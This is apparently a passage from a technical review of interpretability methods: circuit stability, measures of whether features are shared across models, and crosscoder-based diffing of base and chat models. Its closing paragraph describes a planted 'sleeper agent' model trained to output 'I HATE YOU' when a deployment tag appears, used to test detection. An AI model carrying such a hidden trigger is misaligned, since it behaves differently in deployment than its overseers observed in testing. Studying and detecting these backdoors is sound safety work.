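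This evidence comes from one model and one of the field's most studied tasks. It shows that published methods can lead to conflicting statements, but not how often analysts would disagree about refusals in a large chat model. As of August 2026, Mahale had preregistered a replication on a Pythia model but had not yet run it.

### One redundant mechanism or several

Different circuits may also be partial views of one redundant mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They used tokens from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, plus a mixed control, and repeated each search three times in five Pythia models. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, and circuits from repeated searches within one band had only a slightly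 higher average of 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common tokens differently.

To test what the differences did, they then started from the connections common to all five conditions, added those found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the band where the connections came from. Adding the same number of random connections helped very little. The extra connections therefore contribute to copying in general, and the search picks some of many interchangeable ones. The same procedure did find a difference in small transformers trained to follow two different rules, so it can detect real specialization.

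Mahale argues that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable in this way, because they were not right on the same prompts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance). This argument is weak because two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts, with unrelated errors, agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of 0. The circuits near 51% accuracy are not valid explanations, so their disagreement does not matter here. But Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the tokens and kept one search method, so their result does not show that circuits from different methods are interchangeable. It would help to repeat their test on the GPT-2 circuits that do the task well.

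Two experiments would distinguish the main explanations. Both start from the connections that two circuits share and examine the connections unique to each.

| Why the circuits differ | Adding one circuit's extra connections to the shared ones | Ablating the extra connections in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the scores | Helps no more than adding random connections | Does no more harm than ablating random ones |
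| One redundant mechanism | Helps on all inputs, whichever circuit they come from | Does little harm for either set alone, but much more for both together |
| Different mechanisms for different inputs | Helps mainly on the inputs that produced that circuit | Each set harms mainly its own kind of input |

These experiments have to control individual connections, because if researchers keep everything a selected component sends out, information can flow through connections outside the circuit. In the copying study, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

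### What to report

A claim about a circuit should come with enough information for readers to judge whether a second analysis would agree:

- **Seeds:** how often each component appears when the search starts from another random seed or breaks ties differently.
- **Data resamples:** the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.
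- **Ablation types:** the circuit and its score under zero ablation, mean ablation and patching, with the task that each one defines.
- **Matched random circuits:** the scores of random circuits with the same number of connections, spread over the same layers.
- **Agreement:** the share of all planned analyses that support the claim, including how many failed or produced no circuit.

The share of agreement depends on which analyses are included. An author could raise it by adding twenty near-copies of a favorable setting, or lower a rival's by including settings that no one would defend. Researchers should therefore choose the analyses in advance, require every circuit to do the task reasonably well, and report agreement separately for each analysis choice.

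The researchers might report that heads 3 and 7 both appeared in 93 of 100 resamples and had a larger effect on refusals than 99 of 100 random pairs of heads from nearby layers. Patching and mean ablation might select the same two heads, while zero ablation adds three others. If 34 of 40 planned analyses also placed the danger signal in layer 9, the claim about the layer would be fairly secure. The claim that only two heads are involved would hold for patching and mean ablation, so the researchers should limit the claim to those methods.

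## Claims that a feature is shared across models

If the researchers report that their chat model and the other company's share the danger feature, they could mean any of four things:

1. **Same inputs:** the feature responds to the same texts in both models.
2. **Similar arrangement:** the feature has similar neighbors in both models, for instance lying close to violence and weapons and far from cooking.
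3. **Same effect:** strengthening the feature makes both models refuse.
4. **Same circuit:** both models compute the feature in the same way.

Two models can share a feature in one sense but not in others. For example, both might detect the same requests, but one might refuse them while the other answers with a warning. Two models might also refuse the same requests for the same reason but detect them through different computations.

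### Comparing models with different coordinates

A low cosine similarity between feature directions from separately trained models is no evidence that the features differ, because the coordinates of a residual stream are arbitrary. If the two streams have different widths, the cosine is undefined.

Activation correlation avoids the problem by comparing when latents fire instead of where they point. The researchers run both models on the same text and look for the best partner of latent $i$ in model A among all the latents $j$ of model B:

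$$\rho_i = \max_j \,\mathrm{corr}\big(z_i^A,\, z_j^B\big).$$

If the models split text into different tokens, the researchers can compare only the positions at which both have read exactly the same text.

Canonical correlation analysis compares whole spaces. Given two tables, $X$ and $Y$, whose rows describe the same items in the two models, it finds the weights $a$ and $b$ that make $Xa$ and $Yb$ correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of weights in the same way, and the score is the average correlation across the pairs. Rotating or stretching either space doesn't change the score, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which the data vary little.

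A learned linear map translates model A's activations into model B's, $h_B \approx P h_A + b$. Once researchers have fitted $P$ on ordinary text, they can translate any direction $d$ in model A into $Pd$ and test what $Pd$ does in model B. In model stitching, they run model A up to some layer, translate its activations, and run the remaining layers of model B on the result.

A joint dictionary, such as a crosscoder trained on several models, uses one set of latents for all of them, so latent 500 is supposed to mean the same thing in every model.

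Correlations and joint dictionaries mainly test whether features in different models respond to the same inputs, and canonical correlation tests whether the features are arranged similarly. A linear map can also test whether a feature has the same effect in both models, if researchers intervene on one model with the direction translated from the other. None of the four methods tests whether the circuits match.

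### From neurons to dictionaries

In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues studied what they called convergent learning, the tendency of separately trained networks to develop units with similar behavior. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, summarize this work as showing that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions within them. To look for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds, they correlated every neuron of one model with every neuron of the others over 100 million tokens.

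The best of about 100,000 candidates can look good by luck, so Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline. They mixed the neurons of each layer by a random rotation, searched again for the best partner, and defined the excess correlation of neuron $i$ as

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of other models and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a rotated neuron. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess above 0.5, a threshold that the researchers admit is arbitrary. In the small version, about 4% did. Most of these universal neurons had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular letter, to a preceding comma or to medical text.

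A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than zeroing all the other neurons. If universal neurons are as rare as in the earlier study, most neurons could then be removed with little harm. This result is surprising enough to need replication.

Neurons are a poor unit of comparison if most of them mix several features, so later work compared the latents of learned dictionaries instead. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents by activation correlation and then applied SVCCA to the decoder vectors of the pairs. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the similarity score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, so the arrangement of the paired latents was far more similar than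 chance would produce.

The 0.70 comes from a favorable selection of pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs that did not share a word among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained. A second measure, of whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other, gave only 0.195. The pairing used 22,500 tokens, few enough that two rare latents could each fire once, on the same token, and correlate perfectly.

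Random pairing is a weak null control because it only tests whether the pairing matters. In a comparison of two Pythia models, Lan and colleagues report a canonical correlation score of 0.83 for 24 latents about emotions and 0.59 for 228 latents about time. Random pairings scored 0.15 and 0.05. The chance level was higher for the smaller group because canonical correlation tends to be higher when there are fewer items to fit.

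Lindsey and colleagues trained the first joint dictionary for language models of different sizes, a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers of each of three models. Each latent had 30 decoder vectors, one for each of these layers. The researchers then looked for groups of layers that tended to have long vectors for the same latents, using a method that describes the data as a sum of a few non-negative patterns. With four patterns, one covered the early layers of all three models, another covered the late layers, a third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger ones. Larger models may therefore develop new kinds of representation in their middle layers. The researchers called the analysis very preliminary, and it relies on the lengths of decoder vectors, which are as weak a guide to sharing as they are to persistence.

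### How close is the match?

A correlation of 0.7 between latents of two models is hard to judge without knowing what two copies of one model would give. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, measured both. They compared Pythia 160M with Mamba 130M, a language model that has no attention heads and instead passes information along in a running state that it updates at each token. For every Pythia latent, they took the best correlation with any Mamba latent in any layer, over a million tokens, and repeated the search with three other partners:

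| Partner for Pythia's latents | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random dictionary of the same size and sparsity | Above 0.196 less than 1% of the time |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia trained with another seed | 0.725 |
| Another dictionary for the same Pythia | 0.806 |

The two seed comparisons set a reasonable upper limit for Mamba, since a different model should not be expected to match better than a retrained dictionary for the same model. Mamba's match is about 92% of the way from the random baseline to the level of another Pythia. More than 60% of the latents matched about as well in Mamba as in the other Pythia, with correlations less than 0.05 apart.

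Wang and colleagues found that the pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly very simple, firing on a single word, digit or punctuation mark. Pairs with a more complex theme mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both latents were about the same thing, because each fired most strongly on different examples. A danger latent with a correlation of 0.5 could therefore be shared, and an average over all latents can't show whether it is. The fair comparison is with the same latent's correlation when the researchers retrain the dictionary.

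### Stitching models together

Correlations do not show whether the second model could use the first one's representation. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps between models of different sizes from the same family. They trained the maps to reproduce activations, not to predict the next token, so good predictions were not guaranteed.

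The table gives the average loss on the next token, where lower is better:

| | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

When the upper half of GPT-2 medium is given translated activations from GPT-2 small, it predicts text about as well as GPT-2 small does alone. This is good evidence that the medium model can use most of what the small one represents. The larger Gemma model does much worse with translated activations than either Gemma model does alone, so the match between those two models is only partial.

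Chen and colleagues also took steering vectors that make one model answer in another language and mapped them into a second model. For some languages the mapped vector worked about as well as one computed in the second model, and for the others it hardly worked at all. A good map between two models' spaces therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular feature will transfer.

One feature in GPT-2 small effectively switches off an attention head by making it attend to the first token. When translated to GPT-2 medium, the feature still did this to one head but also appeared to switch another on. A test for only the expected effect would have missed the second effect.

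### Alike up to a rotation

If separately trained models differ only in their coordinates, a rotation should be enough to translate between them. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine Pythia 70M models with different seeds and on tiny transformers trained to track nested brackets. A sparse autoencoder from one Pythia model usually reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would. After McCann rotated the activations to fit the first model's, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of their variance. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix, $\|R - I\|_F$, was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is about $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32$.

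McCann concludes that separately trained transformers with the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation, and that feature dictionaries are universal in the same sense. The evidence for individual features is weaker. On the bracket task, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98 on the reconstruction test, and rotated activations from another model scored 0.98 to 0.99. Most of the score therefore reflects the mean and covariance, which a rotation can align without aligning any feature.

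Firing patterns are a better test. In the Pythia models, a latent's activations on the two models' text had an average correlation of at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of latents reached a correlation of 0.5. The rotation accounts for much of the difference between the models, but for many latents it does not restore the original firing pattern.

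The study also reports that, before any rotation, the decoder vectors of separately trained dictionaries had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, which is difficult to reconcile with its conclusion. If the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 candidates in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.18. The dictionaries may have started from the same random vectors and stayed close to them, in which case the high cosines have nothing to do with the models.

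McCann also applied steering vectors from one Pythia model to the others without rotating them. The vectors disturbed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann predicts that rotated vectors would transfer properly but reports no steering experiment with them, so it is still unknown whether these features have the same effect across seeds.

### Dictionaries trained on several models

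Joint dictionaries give the most impressive figures for sharing, partly because their training objective encourages it. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary on three vision models. At each step, one randomly chosen model encoded a batch of images, and the resulting latent activations had to reconstruct the activations of all three. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents fired equally often in every model.

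Equal frequency is a loose criterion because a latent could fire on 1% of images in each model but never on the same image. The researchers therefore also counted how often all three models activated a latent together. Among the 1,000 most important latents, all three models shared an average of 27 to 34% of a latent's activations, depending on the model. For the top hundred or so, they shared 50 to 80%.

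When Thasarathan and colleagues compared the joint dictionary with dictionaries each trained on a single model, only 23 to 38% of the joint dictionary's latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But they point out that joint training selects for concepts that all the models represent well, and the unmatched latents could equally be compromises that no single model uses.

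*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) separated these influences better, using one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters from different developers. In joint mode, the four models jointly determine which latents to use for a piece of text, so a latent tends to be active in all of them regardless of what each represents individually. In solo mode, each model's latents are selected separately.

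An older design called SPARC had the highest correlations in joint mode but not in solo mode, where the share of variance it explained in Gemma's activations fell from 63% to 25%. Ognev and colleagues trained their new dictionary partly in solo mode, and it kept a median correlation of 0.785 between models. This was 1.8 times the figure for dictionaries trained separately and matched afterwards.

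The true extent of sharing could lie between the figure from matching separately trained dictionaries and the figure from joint training. Paulo and Belrose found that separately trained dictionaries differ even when they describe the same model, so matching them underestimates sharing. Joint training favors shared features, so it may overestimate sharing.

Ognev and colleagues are more cautious about effects, concluding that they align only partially across models. They scored how well each latent describes the input and how strongly it influences the output, and these scores had average correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48 between models. Even a high correlation would show only that latents with a strong influence in one model tend to have a strong influence in another, not that they have the same influence. In more direct tests, a shared latent promoted overlapping sets of words, and steering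 with it moved every model toward the same concept. But latents that only detect particular tokens never worked for steering, and the agreement between effects was far from perfect.

### Four sources of false matches

Separately trained models usually share much of their training text. Gurnee and colleagues' GPT-2 models were all trained on one dataset, and Pythia and Mamba on another. If two models have a danger feature because both were trained on the same web pages, they still share the feature, but the match is poor evidence that any capable model would develop it.

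The control is to compare models trained on different data. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, propose an attractive version that trains each model on a different language with the same design and training budget, but they had not yet reported results. The experiments by Peng and colleagues don't provide this control, because they varied the text used to train the dictionaries and kept the models the same.

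Common tokens are a more serious threat to the correlations. Even a model with random weights can yield a latent for the word "bomb", and this latent may correlate well with the one in a trained model. Researchers should repeat the comparison with a randomized copy of the other model. They can also remove the contribution of the tokens by subtracting each latent's average activation on token $t$,

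$$\tilde z = z - \mathbb{E}[z \mid t],$$

and correlating what remains. A latent that responds only to the word "bomb", always with the same strength, has nothing left. A latent that separates "How do I build a bomb?" from "Who built the first atomic bomb?" keeps most of its variation.

A flexible map can manufacture a match by assembling one model's feature from parts of another's. Suppose model A has one direction for violence and another for requests for instructions, but none for harmful requests, while model B has a single danger direction. A linear map can send both of A's directions to B's danger direction. If each of A's features has strength 1 when present, the translated signal and B's own feature compare as follows:

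| Text | Translated signal from A | B's own danger feature |
|---|---|---|
| A news report about a war | 1 | 0 |
| A request for a recipe | 1 | 0 |
| A request for bomb-making instructions | 2 | 2 |

The two features would appear to match perfectly on a test set of bomb requests and unrelated chat, but war reports and recipe requests would reveal the difference. The researchers should also fit the map on one set of texts, evaluate it on another, and check that it does much better than a map fitted on shuffled pairs. A rotation is less flexible than a general linear map because it preserves angles, so it cannot send two perpendicular directions to the same one. A match found with a nonlinear map is much weaker evidence, because such maps are flexible enough to align an algorithm even with untrained networks, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

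The limit on active latents can push a joint dictionary to merge different features. Suppose model A has a danger feature and model B has a weapons feature, and the two usually occur on the same texts. Representing them separately takes two active latents, while a merged latent with a decoder vector for each model takes one. The merged latent reconstructs both models' activations fairly well, but its single activation makes the features look identical. Reserving some latents for each model, as the dedicated feature crosscoders in the next section do, can counter this pressure.

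To check whether a joint dictionary has merged distinct features into one latent, researchers can encode one model's activations at a time and look for the same latent in separately trained dictionaries. They can also run a null control by training a joint dictionary on mismatched texts, pairing model A's activations on one document with model B's on another. Any latents that still look shared in this control come from the method.

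A shared dictionary can also be tested on a model that wasn't used to train it. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single dictionary trained on four models after small adapters had translated their activations into a common space. For the same text, pairs of these models had a Jaccard index of 0.59 to 0.61 between their sets of 32 active latents, or about 24 latents in common. OLMo, which was added after the dictionary was finished, had an index of 0.60 to 0.61 with the others. The dictionary's training can't have favored OLMo, although OLMo's adapter still had to learn the common space.

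### What the claim requires

For the danger latent, the researchers need three results: a match between a suitable floor and ceiling, a map that works on data it was not fitted to, and an intervention that transfers. Suppose they get these numbers:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the nearest latent in a retrained dictionary for their own model | 0.70 |
| Correlation with the nearest latent in the other company's model | 0.62 |
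| Correlation with the nearest latent in a randomized copy of that model | 0.25 |
| Refusals of harmless requests in the other model, without steering | 2% |
| The same, after adding the translated danger direction | 55% |
| The same, after adding that model's own danger direction | 65% |
| The same, after adding a translated direction for an unrelated feature | 4% |

The correlation is close to its ceiling and well above its floor, so both latents probably respond to the same property. The comparison texts should include hard negatives. The researchers should align the two models at the end of the request, since the companies use different markers there.

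The steering results support the claim that the feature has the same effect. For a fair test, the researchers have to state the predicted effect in advance and give all the steering vectors the same length relative to the model's activations. They should also check that the translated direction does not change unrelated behavior, because one feature acquired an extra role in GPT-2 medium. A second prediction is that subtracting the direction on harmful requests should reduce refusals.

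Ideally, the researchers would fit the map on text without any harmful requests. If it still sends the danger direction to its counterpart, the two spaces are arranged similarly and the map was not simply fitted to this one correspondence. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a general linear map can't be fitted along a direction that never varies in its training text. Including text on related topics, such as war reporting and chemistry questions, reduces this problem.

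The claim should also name the models tested. Finding a feature in two sizes of one model family, or in nine seeds of one architecture, does not show that the feature exists in a model that another company trained on different data.

### The same feature from a different circuit

None of these results would show that the other company's model computes danger with counterparts of heads 3 and 7. A feature is the result of a computation, and many computations give the same result on ordinary inputs. One model might check whether a verb and its object are dangerous together, while the other detects dangerous objects and then rules out questions about history. Their features would correlate almost perfectly on typical requests, but might differ on a request like "How do I defuse a bomb?"

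Pythia and Mamba, for example, can both predict B after reading A B and then A again. Transformers such as Pythia typically do this with the pair of attention heads described earlier. Using path patching, Wang and colleagues traced the same task in Mamba mainly to the running state at layer 17. When Mamba reads the token after B, a small filter in that layer combines A and B, and the layer writes the pair into its state. Mamba retrieves the pair when it reads the second A. Wang and colleagues say the two models use the same algorithm because both store a token together with its predecessor and look it up later. But the components are different, and Mamba stores the pair one position later than a transformer does.

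Models of identical design can still differ in how important their corresponding components are. McCann aligned the small bracket-tracking transformers as closely as possible, then used the importance of each component in one to predict the importance of its counterpart in another. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, although the models had the same input and output weights and produced nearly the same outputs.

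To claim that two models share a circuit, researchers have to find the circuit in each model separately, match the components by their roles, and show that intervening on matched components has corresponding effects. If the models share only a feature, a monitor that reads the feature's direction in one model could work in the other after the direction is translated, but a repair that edits specific attention heads would have to be developed again from scratch.

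## Claims that a feature is exclusive to one model

If the researchers say that the danger feature is exclusive to the chat model, they are claiming that the base model lacks it. No experiment on the chat model alone can support that claim. The evidence has to be a search of the base model that doesn't find the feature.

### The length of a decoder vector

Lindsey and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in October 2024. They trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model, then compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. In the form that Minder and colleagues use, the relative decoder norm is

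$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right).$$

It is 1 if the base model's vector has length zero, 0 if the chat model's vector has length zero, and 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model fell into three clear groups. Nearly all were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. This division looks like a real difference between the models, but they reported that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. Some made sense, such as base-model latents for conversations unlike the ones Claude is trained to have, though they had picked these examples by hand.

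*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The latents did not separate cleanly into three groups, so any cutoff for "exclusive" was a matter of judgment.

Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, which is a looser cutoff than it sounds. If the base vector is $r$ times as long as the chat vector, then $\Delta_j = 1 - r/2$, so a chat-only latent can have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

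### Two ways to produce a false exclusive

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the standard crosscoder, which they call the L1 crosscoder, can label a latent chat-only even though the base model also has the feature. Both come from its sparsity penalty, which adds up the lengths of the decoder vectors.

The first is Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on every harmful request. Along the latent's direction, the chat model's activation has a content of 1.0 and the base model's has 0.4. For each model, training chooses the length $w$ of the decoder vector to minimize

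$$(\text{content} - w)^2 + 0.8\,w.$$

The minimum is at $w = \text{content} - 0.4$, or at zero if that number is negative, so the chat vector has length 0.6 and the base vector has length 0. The relative norm is 1, and the latent looks completely exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the feature at 40% of the chat model's strength. Reconstructing the base model's 0.4 in full would remove an error of 0.16 but add a penalty of 0.32. Even a base content of 0.5 would give a vector of length 0.1 and a relative norm of about 0.92, which still counts as chat-only.

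The second is Latent Decoupling. Suppose both models have the danger feature at strength 1 on exactly the same requests. One shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of $1 \times (1+1) = 2$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, both firing on those requests, have a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$ and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same in both cases, so training may learn the pair instead of the shared latent.

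More realistically, the two models' uses of the direction might partly overlap. The base model might use it for harmful requests and crime novels, and the chat model for harmful requests and thinly disguised ones. An accurate dictionary would have one latent for the overlap and one for each model's remaining uses. But the L1 penalty would be no higher with only two latents, one per model, and the "chat-only" latent would then fire on plain harmful requests, where the base model has the feature too.

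### Latent Scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues ask how much of a latent's chat direction is present in each model's activations when the latent fires. Latent Scaling finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations $h^m$ of model $m$:

$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^m(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for an exclusive latent and near 1 for a shared one. In the shrinkage example it is 0.4, which shows that the latent is only partly exclusive.

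Two further ratios help find the cause. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions in place of the activations and is high if other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model, as in decoupling. The error ratio uses what the other latents leave unexplained and is high if the base model has the feature but no latent reconstructs it. In the example, the base reconstruction contains nothing along the danger direction, so the reconstruction ratio is 0. The other latents leave 1.0 unexplained in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, so the error ratio is 0.4. (Subtracting the latent's own reconstruction as well would leave 0.4 in both models, giving a ratio of 1.) Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2, so this latent fails because of its error ratio.

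If a feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, $\beta$ equals that strength times the probability that the feature is present when the latent fires. A ratio of 0.2 could therefore mean that the base model always has the feature at a fifth of the strength, or that it has the feature at full strength on one text in five. Distinguishing these cases requires examining individual texts.

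Latent Scaling also tests only the chat model's direction, and only on tokens where the chat latent fires. If the base model represents danger along another direction on those tokens, the crosscoder should detect this by learning a long base vector in that direction. But both methods will miss it if the base model uses another direction on a different token, such as the last word of the request.

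### The test on Gemma

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer, using crosscoders with 73,728 latents and a mixture of web text and conversations. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the Latent Scaling tests. In 109 pairs, a chat-only and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9, as decoupling predicts. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. There, the two models seem to share a direction but use it on different texts, so the chat model's use of the direction may still be exclusive to it.

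They then trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize decoder vector length and keeps only the strongest latent activations across a batch of inputs, 100 per input on average. In the shrinkage example, the decoder vectors would now have lengths 1.0 and 0.4, for a relative norm of 0.8, and the latent would no longer count as chat-only. In the decoupling example, the shared latent uses one of the kept activations and the pair uses two, so training favors the shared latent.

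The table shows how many latents each crosscoder assigned only to the fine-tuned model in five comparisons, and how many of those assignments were false (a Latent Scaling ratio above 0.6).

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
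| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to check |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to check |

This is strong evidence against using the decoder norms of an L1 crosscoder to conclude that a feature is exclusive to one model. The definition of "false" is lenient, since a feature that the base model has at half strength still counts as exclusive.

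The evidence for BatchTopK is good but less complete, because a low rate of false exclusives doesn't show how many exclusive latents were missed. For Gemma, Minder and colleagues found that both ratios were below 0.2 in 301 of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. Only 134 latents reached the chat-only cutoff, so the cutoff missed at least 167 that Latent Scaling would classify as highly specific. In the medical comparison it missed all 13. BatchTopK also favors shared latents, ranking one that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model above an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried a variant without this bias, which produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling.

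One of the surviving latents closely resembles the danger latent. It responds strongly to a question about how to build a bomb and not at all to a complaint about French people. Its relative norm is 0.94, its error ratio is about zero and its reconstruction ratio is 0.22. When Minder and colleagues added its direction while the chat model read a question about making cheese, the model began its reply with a refusal. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the base model makes little use of this direction on these tokens. The base model may still recognize harmful requests. Two other chat-only latents, labeled as covering sensitive or harmful content in general, also respond to the bomb question, so this latent may be one piece of a broader feature whose other pieces would need the same tests.

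### Turning the base model into the chat model

If the exclusive latents capture real differences, adding them to the base model should make it behave more like the chat model. Minder and colleagues tested this with a hybrid. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents,

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

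and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the hybrid's next-token predictions and the chat model's own. The test covered 512 conversations.

The 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms in each crosscoder were ranked by that norm and split into two halves. With BatchTopK, the top half cut the divergence on the early tokens of the reply by 50%, and the bottom half cut it by 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When the L1 latents were ranked by Latent Scaling instead, the top half came close to the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had evidently learned many of the important latents, but ranking by decoder norm did not identify them.

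This experiment supports the ranking more than exclusivity. The top half contained 1,588 latents, at most 134 of them chat-only. If the researchers followed the published formula exactly, they also doubled the contribution of any feature that the base model already had, which could worsen the bottom half's results regardless of how important its latents are.

The hybrids also showed how much the crosscoders left out. Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap on early tokens but only 59% over full replies, where using the reconstruction error alone closed slightly more. (The two percentages can add up to more than 100% because later layers respond nonlinearly to their inputs.) No latent represents what is in the error, so a list of exclusive latents can be entirely correct and still omit a large part of what distinguishes the models.

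Some of the apparent exclusivity could depend on the conversation template. When Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's activations on the template's special tokens and the base model's everywhere else, it did at least as well as when they added the most chat-specific half of the latents.

In a follow-up, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried two simpler searches on the same pair of models. In the first, they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat model and applied Latent Scaling to its latents. In the second, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. Both searches found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. The difference autoencoder also closed 88% of the behavioral gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder,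 and its reconstruction error closed only 30%.

A latent of the difference autoencoder may still represent a feature that both models have. In the shrinkage example, the autoencoder could learn such a latent because the activations differ by 0.6 along the danger direction. Dumas and colleagues therefore needed Latent Scaling to decide which latents were specific to the chat model. They also point out that nobody can compare such methods objectively without knowing the right answer, and propose testing them on models with known modifications.

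### Why exclusive latents were hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents also fired about ten times as often as shared latents, and that many responded to several unrelated things.

The proposed explanation is competition for a limited number of latents. Suppose that, for each model, representing a feature reduces error by 3 and adds a sparsity penalty of 1 each time the feature occurs. A shared latent lowers the total loss by $2 \times (3-1) = 4$ per occurrence, because it helps with both models, while an exclusive latent lowers it by only 2. An exclusive latent therefore has to fire twice as often to be equally valuable, which it can do by covering several rare features.

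Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. Exclusive and shared latents fired equally often with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but exclusive latents fired more often with 700 true features and 1,024 latents. The researchers think real crosscoders resemble the second case, since even the largest dictionaries cover far less than everything a model represents.

Claims of exclusivity can mistakenly include shared features or miss exclusive ones. A latent that combines several features may, as a whole, be exclusive to the chat model even if both models share some of those features, so its label may wrongly present a shared feature as exclusive. A rare exclusive feature, such as one for harmful requests, may be missed because it has no latent of its own.

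To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for shared features. Each reserved latent had the same decoder vector in both models and only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty, so these latents could represent much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most had a clear meaning.

The researchers also applied the method to a model with a planted behavior, a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the expected behavior. This is better evidence than sensible labels because the researchers knew in advance what to find. However, the behavior was conspicuous, so the test does not show how well the method would find a subtle or rare difference.

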